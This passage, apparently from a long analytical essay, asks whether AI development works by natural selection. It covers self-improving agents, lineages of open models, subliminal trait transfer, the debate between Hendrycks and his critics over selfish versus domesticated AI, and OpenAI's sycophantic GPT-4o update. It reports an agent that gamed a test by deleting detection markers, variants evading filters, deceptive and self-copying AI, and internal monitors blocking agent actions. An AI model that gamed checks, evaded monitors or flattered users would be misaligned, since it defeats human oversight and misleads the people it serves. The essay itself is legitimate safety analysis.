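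The language model's weights never changed, so all of the improvement came from the code around it. One useful change let the agent view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. These changes also helped other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. An agent's design can therefore pass from one model to another without any weights being copied, which is a good reason to treat agents as a population of their own.

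Two further experiments help to separate selection from other causes of improvement. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so the editor never improved, and progress soon slowed. In the other, there was no archive, and the system always modified the latest working agent, so there was only one possible parent at a time. In Price equation terms, nearly all the change in this second version is transmission, because agents differ from their parents but hardly compete with each other. The full system outperformed both versions, and its advantage over the second suggests that having a choice of parents helped.

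The Darwin Gödel Machine gained its advantage without always breeding from the best agent. Scores twice fell from parent to child in the final winner's lineage, and a stricter selection rule would have ended the lineage there. The system is designed to weaken selection to avoid this. An agent with a slightly lower score and no children can be more likely to reproduce than a higher-scoring agent with many, and every agent in the archive stays there.

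An agent that performs well does not necessarily produce descendants that perform well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), therefore scores an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by how much milk its daughters give.

People still choose the tests in all these systems, so the process resembles breeding. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that agents can rewrite both the code that does the tasks and the procedure they use to propose improvements.

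A search by many agents is not always evolution in this sense. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents reached it in about 88 hours and spent another 17 writing it out in a form a computer could check. Lo and Zhao compare this to evolution because the agents tried many approaches and built on the promising ones. But agents that share their findings are more like colleagues than like parents and offspring, and it is hard to assign a shared idea to any one agent's line of descent.

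### Family resemblance among open models

Open models let researchers study descent in a population that nobody designed as an experiment. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models, and each model's page can name the model it came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these links to build family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. One model from IBM had 18 children, most of them compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had children, yet the family grew to 147 models over five generations. The longest lines in the data run to nearly 40 generations.

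Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata, the labels on its page such as task, language and licence, as its DNA. They counted the terms in each model's labels, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were for pairs of models. They included only fine-tuning links, so that every child had one parent.

Models in the same family were much more alike than models paired at random, and the resemblance faded over the generations, as would be expected if traits were inherited. Five other versions of the measure gave the same general result.

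Laufer and colleagues found that sibling models were usually more alike than parent and child. Random mutation in a species with one parent would cause the opposite. Suppose a parent has ten labels and two of them change at random in each of its two children. Each child then differs from the parent in two places, but the children may differ from each other in four. If the same two changes occur in both children, the children are identical but still differ from the parent in two places. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes in open models are both frequent and directed. In some groups of four related models, however, a parent and child were more alike than two siblings.

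The changes in individual labels support this conclusion. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the licences that matched the direction of 84% of these changes. If the changes had been random, no ordering would have matched much more than half. The ordering runs broadly from restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones, and some of the changes appeared to breach the parent's terms. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to only English. Documentation shrank by about half from parent to child, and about 30% of derived models had documentation marked as automatically generated.

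Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends are responses to pressure from the environment, such as demand for English-language products. That may be true, but the trends come from comparing children with their parents, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and are not evidence of selection. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences left more descendants. The trend could exist without that, for example if developers prefer to put permissive licences on the models they fine-tune.

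The metadata are also weak evidence of how the models behave. Fine-tuning software may write nearly the same documentation for two developers who use it, making their models look like close siblings however much the weights differ. Hugging Face does not verify a model's stated parent, so the family trees are only as accurate as the developers' reports.

The models themselves provide better evidence of heredity. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) created 25 small family trees from three base models, so they knew the true parent of every model. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it assign a higher probability to the training examples, and its descendants keep some of this increase even after training on other tasks. By measuring these traces, Ogawa and colleagues identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with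 about 17% for guessing in a typical tree. That result required the original training examples.

Inheritance is incomplete because fine-tuning erases some of what the parent model knew. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether one model descends from another by comparing what the parent knows with what the child has kept and lost. Models can also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts designed to attack a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models did. Developers who choose a base model for its abilities may therefore spread its flaws without knowing it.

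### How much of the change is due to selection?

When engineers can write an improvement directly into the next generation, a population can change quickly with very little selection. Lo and Zhao show this with a mathematical model in which every member of a population chooses one of two actions each generation, and chance decides which action succeeds. Members that chose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds.

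Lo and Zhao begin with a population that suits a probability of 0.4 and then change the probability to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already has the best behaviour for the new conditions. The rest grow more slowly than they could. They ask how long the population takes to remove 99% of this shortfall in growth.

Selection alone takes about 145 generations, because the well-adapted lineage is very rare at first. If the other lineages can also learn, closing a tenth of the gap each generation and passing on what they learned, it takes only 22. If they also try one improvement of random size each generation before learning, it takes about 6.

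The shortfall shrinks exponentially in the long run, and the rate depends on the process:

$$\text{selection alone: } 2\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{with inherited learning: } -2\ln(1-\lambda)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the well-adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation. In this example the rates are 0.16 and 0.21. The rate with inherited learning does not contain $\Delta$. Learning makes the two lineages increasingly alike, so selection has less to act on, and over time nearly all the remaining improvement comes from learning.

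In much the same way, AI engineers pass on what they have learned, which is another reason not to attribute every rise in test scores to selection.

The model assumes that learning moves towards the right behaviour. When Lo and Zhao gave the learners a wrong target, more searching only brought them to it sooner. Selection by actual results eventually corrected the population, but this correction is slow when the wrong target is close to the right one. As a real example of a faulty target, they cite a test for false reports of tool use in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect such reports.

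### Inheritance outside the family tree

Fine-tuning passes weights from a parent model to its child, but AI systems can also inherit traits from models outside their own family. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. A company can distil a rival's model by collecting its answers, without seeing the weights. Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, but they need to receive the DNA itself, whereas a language model can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait.

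A student model fine-tuned on a teacher model's output can pick up the teacher's traits even when the output never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw away any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

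Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models that started from different weights. They proposed that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other ways. If they are right, subliminal learning would mostly occur between models descended from the same starting weights.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one set-up, a student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training,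 it did so in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when there was none. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for models to pass on traits.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later reported that the effect can occur without LoRA, and between models that differ in their starting weights, training data, size or design. In some models, the frequency of each number was enough to transmit much of the preference. These experiments used base models, which had not yet had the training that makes a chatbot, so they do not show that Nief and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is still most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

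Traits can also last for more than one generation. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tested chains of models in which each model learned from the one before. If the trait reached the first student, it weakened slowly in later ones instead of vanishing. Students don't always inherit exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student's preference for a related colour could increase more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. This inheritance is imprecise, but it still meets Godfrey-Smith's standard.

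Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their weights. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction, except that a merged model can have more than two parents. Merges were much rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model, but if they become common, nearly all the family trees there could join into one network. Ogawa and colleagues left merges out of their study because a model with several parents does not fit on a tree.

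Designs spread even more freely than weights, because researchers publish them. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 design features that different research groups seem to have invented independently, three to five times each. One is attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input. Spiro compares these features to the camera-like eye, which evolved separately in several groups of animals. Unlike those animals, AI researchers can copy designs from one another, since they read one another's papers and attend the same conferences, so Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits.

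Borrowing between model families makes selection harder to detect. If a trait becomes common in ten families, it may have succeeded independently in each, or it may have arisen once and spread by imitation. Biologists can often tell the difference by tracing descent, but that works poorly when a model may get its weights from one ancestor, its style from another company's chatbot and its design from a published paper.

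### Do changes to AI designs resemble mutations?

Spiro's main claim is that AI designs evolve by the same statistical laws as organisms. The evidence comes from ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or alter one part of an AI system to see how much it contributes. Biologists similarly measure how mutations affect an organism's fitness. Most mutations do harm or make little difference, and a few help.

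Spiro collected 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In 568 of them, researchers had removed a whole component. Removal made performance worse in 68% of cases, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1–6% of mutations were beneficial. The effects were distributed much as in biology, with many modest ones and a long tail of very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that the shape of this distribution depends on the range of possible designs and not on how they are searched, and that the larger share of helpful changes shows the advantage of engineers' foresight over blind mutation.

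The 13% figure is not very secure because it combines two sets of experiments with very different results. Spiro picked 140 of the experiments by hand from well-known papers, and none of the changes in them helped. A language model extracted the other 795 from a larger set of papers, and 15.3% of the changes in those helped. Spiro attributes the difference to the kinds of changes tested. The hand-picked experiments only removed components, while the extracted set also included experiments that replaced one component with another, which can improve performance.

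This explanation does not work, because the 13% figure covers only removals. If the 568 removals include all 140 hand-picked ones, the roughly 74 that helped must all be among the other 428, a rate of 17%. Removals therefore helped 0% or 17% of the time, depending on how Spiro collected the data. Well-known papers may contain fewer useless components. The language model may also have misjudged which results were improvements. Spiro's formula counts any increase as an improvement unless someone reverses the sign, even for measures such as error rate, where a higher number is worse.

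Foresight would be an odd explanation for the 13%. Researchers usually remove a component to show that it was worth including. If the system works better without it, they have found a flaw in the design, so a high rate of helpful removals doesn't suggest skilled design.

The match in shape is also weaker than it first appears. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only one virus and one bacterial gene, and generated artificial data for the other organisms from published summaries. The two closest matches in shape, fruit flies and yeast, both rely on this artificial data. One measure of the shape of the harmful effects is 0.65 for AI, compared with about 0.4 for fruit flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. Spiro says 0.65 is within the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above that range.

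Ordinary software may show the same pattern. Programmers sometimes break lines of code on purpose to check that their tests catch the fault, and the effects of these changes are also skewed, with a long tail of harmful ones. Anything made of many interdependent parts might behave this way, whether or not it evolved. Spiro acknowledges this and relies on the combination of several patterns, including the repeated inventions and the growth in the number of AI designs. That number rose slowly, then quickly, and then began to level off, as the number of species can after a mass extinction. But new products often spread along the same curve. Laufer and colleagues found this curve in the ten largest model families on Hugging Face and compared it to the spread of other innovations through a network.

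Even a perfect match would not settle whether selection acts on AI designs. An ablation experiment measures how well a system performs with a part missing, but not its fitness, which depends on whether other developers copy the design. A test of selection would have to follow designs with and without some feature and count how many later systems descended from each group.

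## Does selection make AI systems selfish, or does it domesticate them?

If people copy some AI systems more than others, they could end up favouring systems that serve them or systems that exploit them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects them to favour systems that exploit them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition will make the most influential AI agents selfish even if many developers build safe ones. His critics reply that people breed AI much as they breed dogs. Both sides rely mainly on theory and analogy, because neither has measured whether selfish systems leave more descendants than docile ones.

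### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks has two premises. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He supports the first premise, the easier half of his argument, by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them, new systems will resemble old ones, and people will copy some more than others.

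The second premise depends on an unusual meaning of "selfish". Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Genes for this behaviour spread even though the lions don't intend to spread them. By this definition, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly.

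Hendrycks gives several reasons why such behaviour might spread even if no developer wants a dangerous system. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that a business cannot easily switch off is more likely to survive, and one that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is. Competition also pushes companies to stop checking their agents' work, because checking is slow, and eventually to let AI design the next AI.

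Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with modern language models as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas language models learn abilities that their makers neither planned nor fully understand. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that any system was copied more because it acted against people.

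Animals do evolve to cooperate, so Hendrycks also has to explain why AI would not evolve to cooperate with people. He goes through the main routes by which cooperation evolves:

- **Reciprocity.** Helping others pays if they return the favour, or if a good reputation brings help from someone else. But this works only while the other side has something to offer. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks far more capable AI systems would have as little reason to cooperate with people.
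- **Kin selection.** A gene for helping relatives can spread when $rb > c$, where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $r$ is how closely the two are related. AI systems have far more in common with each other than with people, so kin selection would favour AI that helps other AI.
- **Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members do not. For this to protect people, groups that include people would have to outcompete groups made up only of AI systems.
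- **Moral reasoning.** More intelligent systems might discover that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks answers that this helps only if reason can discover moral truths, if those truths are good for people, and if AI systems then act on them.

The argument from reciprocity applies only while AI systems depend on people. For now, people supply the electricity and hardware and decide which systems to copy, so a system that served them badly could lose its resources or stop being copied. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could work during this period, but his prediction concerns what happens once AI no longer needs people.

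### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a mathematical model of the argument and noted that biology and economics have many suitable ones. He wanted the model to include two features. First, people would copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least in the early days, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, people would be able to reward AI agents for good results, as employers do with staff they cannot watch all the time. If the agents still did no useful work, people might stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

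A small calculation shows why the request is reasonable. Suppose that agents which break rules earn 10% more than honest ones, and that users copy agents in proportion to their earnings but delete any that they catch. If users catch a share $p$ of the rule-breakers in each generation, the fitness of rule-breaking relative to honesty is

$$1.1\,(1-p)$$

Rule-breakers spread if this is greater than 1, which requires $p$ to be below 1/11, or about 9%, and die out if $p$ is higher. Hendrycks has in mind a skilful agent that breaks rules only when nobody is likely to notice, which would keep $p$ low. But the people looking for rule-breakers may become more skilful too, and he estimates neither the gain from cheating nor the chance of being caught.

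### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this implies selfish AI. They draw on a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions that together form what he calls a Darwinian space. The clearest cases of natural selection sit in one region of this space, and marginal ones, such as slime moulds or competing empires, lie further away.

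One dimension is how accurate the copying is. When a cell copies its DNA, it makes about one error per 100,000 letters, then corrects almost all of them. Natural selection needs accurate copying so that good traits last, but it also needs a few errors to supply new variants. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so useful variation in AI has to come mainly from something other than copying errors. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not make clear what that source is.

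The size of the changes also matters. Organisms mostly change in small steps, and natural selection works best when similar variants have similar fitness, because a population can then improve gradually. AI developers, however, can throw out an entire design and start again.

Inheritance can be vertical, from parents to offspring, or horizontal, between members of the same generation. Boudry and Friederich think that constant borrowing between rival AI systems weakens natural selection. Another dimension is how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on luck or circumstances.

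Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. People can direct evolution by choosing which changes to try and which variants to keep. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to the second choice, since even random variation will produce very different results if someone chooses among the variants.

They are right to single out that choice, because the other dimensions have little bearing on selfishness. Accurate copying and small steps help selection build complicated adaptations, but those adaptations could be friendly or hostile. Horizontal inheritance also does not prevent harmful traits from evolving. Gene-swapping among bacteria, for example, has helped antibiotic resistance spread. The case against selfish AI therefore depends on who does the selecting and what they want.

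### The comparison with dogs

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. An animal population that escapes and breeds freely again has gone feral.

Selection usually favors selfishness, but domestication can do the opposite while still meeting Lewontin's conditions. For many breeds of dog, owners killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, so docile dogs left more offspring.

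Boudry and Friederich think AI is in a similar position. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and reproduced. Developers are also likely to weed out systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

On this view, Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners. Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he explains that he deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because competition limits what people can choose. A company that picks its most profitable system, for example, may not be picking the one its staff would prefer.

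Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and governments regulate the industry. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades.

These examples refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are not very similar to AI. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that cheats for its user may harm only strangers, so the user has less reason to get rid of it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI also has far more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, and that its makers understand it less well. On the lack of understanding, they reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although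 some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich are less worried that AI will fool its breeders. A selfish system that understood how people were testing it could pretend to be docile, but they object that using deception to explain where selfishness comes from is circular, because the system must already be selfish before it has a reason to pretend. That objection is fair, but selection could favour hidden flaws without any pretence. If developers discard the models whose flaws they notice, the remaining flaws will tend to be hard to notice.

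### Breeders, ecosystems and the problem of control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and they distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria of success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, there is no human selector, and the systems that succeed are whichever ones get copied in an open environment. These scenarios correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI. They agree that the ecosystem scenario is more dangerous, but they do not trust breeders to stay in control.

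Part of their reason is that developers select AI for intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, farmers bred animals and plants for traits that did not affect people's control over them. Unlike higher milk yield in a cow, greater intelligence may make an AI system better at deceiving people and escaping from them.

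The claim about farm animals does not fit dogs, since breeders selected dogs for docility itself. A stronger version of the argument is that two things developers want, capability and docility, may conflict. The formula that Frank uses for both selection and learning shows what would happen then. Leaving out transmission bias and chance, the change in a population's average docility in one generation is

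$$\Delta d = V f_d + C f_c$$

Here $f_d$ and $f_c$ are the strengths of selection for docility and capability, $V$ is the variance of docility, and $C$ is the covariance between docility and capability. Suppose $V$ is 1 and $C$ is −0.5, so that more capable variants tend to be less docile. If developers select with strength 1 for docility and 3 for capability, docility changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It falls even though the developers control all the copying and are trying to increase it. If $C$ were 0, docility would rise by 1.

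So control of reproduction does not guarantee docile AI. The outcome also depends on how strongly developers select for docility and on whether capability and docility conflict.

Müller and colleagues also argue that AI has too many breeders. Boudry quotes them at length on this in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* A company may select its models for docility, but anyone can copy and modify an open model. Websites may then select for versions that keep users engaged, and criminals for versions that get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this kind of selection resembles ecology more than farming.

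Their last objection is that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one AI variant in 1,000 can evade a filter that removes 99% of the others. Evaders make up 9% of the survivors after one round of filtering and 91% after two. A weaker filter that removed only half of the others would leave evaders at 0.4% after two rounds.

The strict filter is still better if the survivors cannot reproduce, because it removes nearly 99% of the population in the first round. If they can reproduce, most of the next generation will be variants that the filter cannot stop. How much this matters for AI therefore depends on whether developers can still find and delete those variants some other way.

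### Many breeders and strong chess programs

Boudry published a condensed version of his essay as a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. He agrees that people should not let AI evolve in the wild, but thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close that is. They had described the self-editing agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario, but Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests.

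Boudry also denies that breeding becomes ecology when there are many breeders. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. These breeders wanted different things, so dogs evolved in many directions, and Boudry argues that the variety of human aims likewise makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. He would compare a company's addictive chatbot to a cigarette, because the harm comes from people seeking profit and calling the chatbot selfish explains nothing further.

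This argument is persuasive about AI systems in general, but variety gives less protection against a single dangerous lineage. Many docile systems would not offset the danger from one that could copy itself, because that system, unlike a vicious dog, would not need an owner to breed it.

Boudry's main example on intelligence is chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now beat every human player, yet they are no harder to control. Boudry concludes that a desire for power does not come automatically with intelligence and would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

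Chess programs show that one kind of ability can increase without any loss of control. But a chess program knows nothing about its users, its own training or the computer it runs on, so playing better chess could hardly help it escape. Boudry and Friederich call such knowledge situational awareness, and they use chess programs as an example of software that lacks it. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with situational awareness, because those systems will be more powerful. The example therefore leaves open whether capability and control conflict in the kind of AI that developers are trying to build.

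In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control it completely. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a model fails disastrously once in a million conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Over a billion conversations with the public, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

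In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that judging by behaviour is nothing new, since dog breeders never saw genes either. That is true, but a breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, while a developer can put a flawed model on thousands of machines in a day.

### Disagreements about words, facts and caution

Some of this dispute is about words. Hendrycks and Boudry could agree on every fact about an addictive app, but Hendrycks would call it selfish because it spreads while harming its users, and Boudry would blame the company that designed it. Whether companies choosing the most profitable AI counts as "natural" selection is also a question of definition, and answering it would not tell us which systems the market favours.

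The disagreement about deception is partly about what the word means and partly about whether deceiving affects a model's future. Boudry reserves "deception" for false signals that benefit the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. He thinks language models have no such interests and only imitate the deceptive people described in their training data. He writes that a released model's future does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. But in his earlier essay he argued that deception lowers an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive. If so, a model's influence on its successors does depend on whether it deceives, and especially on whether anyone notices. Müller and colleagues add that a false answer can give a system power over people regardless of where the habit of deceiving came from.

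Other factual questions are whether more capable models are harder to control, how many flaws developers' tests catch, and how close AI systems are to copying themselves without help. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already done so. On whether more capable models are harder to control, Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models do better on tests of alignment, meaning how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. This is evidence that selection for good behaviour has so far kept up with selection for capability, but it is weaker evidence about flaws the tests do not measure.

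Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about how cautious to be while these questions remain open. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which in the 1992 Rio Declaration holds that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. Because some experts think AI could destroy human society, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that caution also harms people, and he blames it for delays to nuclear power, genetically modified rice and a COVID-19 vaccine. He accepts, however, that truly catastrophic risks may justify stronger precautions.

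The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Müller and colleagues go further and want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, which must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Such control would be hard to combine with open models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them. The larger disagreement is whether the danger justifies giving up open models, and neither side compares the downsides of each option in any detail.

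Either policy requires some way to tell when a system has become dangerous. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators look for five properties:

1. The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
3. It has some source of variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging with other models.
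4. Something selects among the variants, whether test scores, profits or success at evading control.
5. It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, covering prompts and memories as well as models. Some of their proposed limits are simple prohibitions, such as barring an agent from obtaining its own cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision.

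The list is more precise than a general warning about evolution, but it does not distinguish breeding from an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five properties to some degree, even though people chose its tests. The prohibitions distinguish the two better because they concern who controls copying. The list would be more useful with a sixth question about who sets the criteria for success and whether that person can change them.

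*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) proposes measurements that could accompany such records. It recommends tracking risk across successive versions, lineages and whole populations, and separating the rate of harmful incidents from their total number. A popular agent may cause more incidents than a rare one because more people use it, so a regulator who looked only at totals could mistake a successful lineage for one that is becoming more dangerous.

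### When AI does more of the breeding

The comparison with dogs assumes that people are the breeders, and that is becoming less true. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported no area of this work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

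Who does the breeding depends on which work Claude leads. If an AI system proposes new designs and people decide which to keep, people are still the breeders, just as they would be if mutations arose by chance. If the AI also writes the tests, judges the results and recommends which model to release, it does much of the selecting. A single percentage for all research and development doesn't distinguish between these cases.

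Human supervision can also become thinner as the number of agents grows. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. These checks don't determine which models have successors, but they show how little of the work people can inspect themselves.

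Boudry and Friederich concluded that AI which improved itself would move even further from blind natural selection, because it could plan its successors with more foresight than any human breeder. They see no reason why superintelligent AI would leave its own evolution to chance.

That is a good argument against Hendrycks's picture of blind competition, but it makes the comparison with dogs much less reassuring. Dogs became docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs. An AI breeder would produce systems that are docile towards people only if it selected for docility, either because it shared that aim or because people enforced it. It might also pass on traits that nobody chose, through subliminal learning.

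In Lo and Zhao's model, faster breeding does not correct a bad selection criterion. They recommend that independent reviewers examine the criteria and that developers test AI-made improvements against broader measures of safety before keeping them. To actually remain the breeders, people would need to control the criteria and decide which improvements to keep, even if AI did all the design work.

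## What have users, markets and tests selected for so far?

A trait can become common among AI systems because people copy systems that have it more often than systems that don't, because training strengthens it, or because companies decide to build it in. Only the first is selection among models. Flattery and cheating, two well-documented traits that developers say they do not want, seem to have spread mainly through training, although users' preferences affected what training rewarded.

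### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it because it was too *sycophantic*, or too quick to agree with people and flatter them. It also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

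OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

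A small change in the mix of rewards can reverse what training favours. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total reward, flattery wins when

$$2w > 1 - w$$

or when $w$ is more than one third. At 30%, training still makes honest answers more likely. At 40%, it makes flattery more likely.

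OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before the release. It ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, and the A/B test was unlikely to correct the bias in training because it had the same bias.

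In this case retraining produced the flattery, and OpenAI's deliberate decision to release the update spread it to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI then decided to go back to the old version instead of training the flattery out of the new one. The updated version had no chance to leave successors, but sycophancy did not disappear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o in general as known for a people-pleasing style.

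OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was substantially less sycophantic. This somewhat supports the view, implied by the essay comparing training to dog breeding, that flattery fades when developers stop rewarding it. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a corrected reward to replace one proxy with another that is harder to notice, and a lower sycophancy score would not reveal the new one.

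### Do users prefer sycophantic models?

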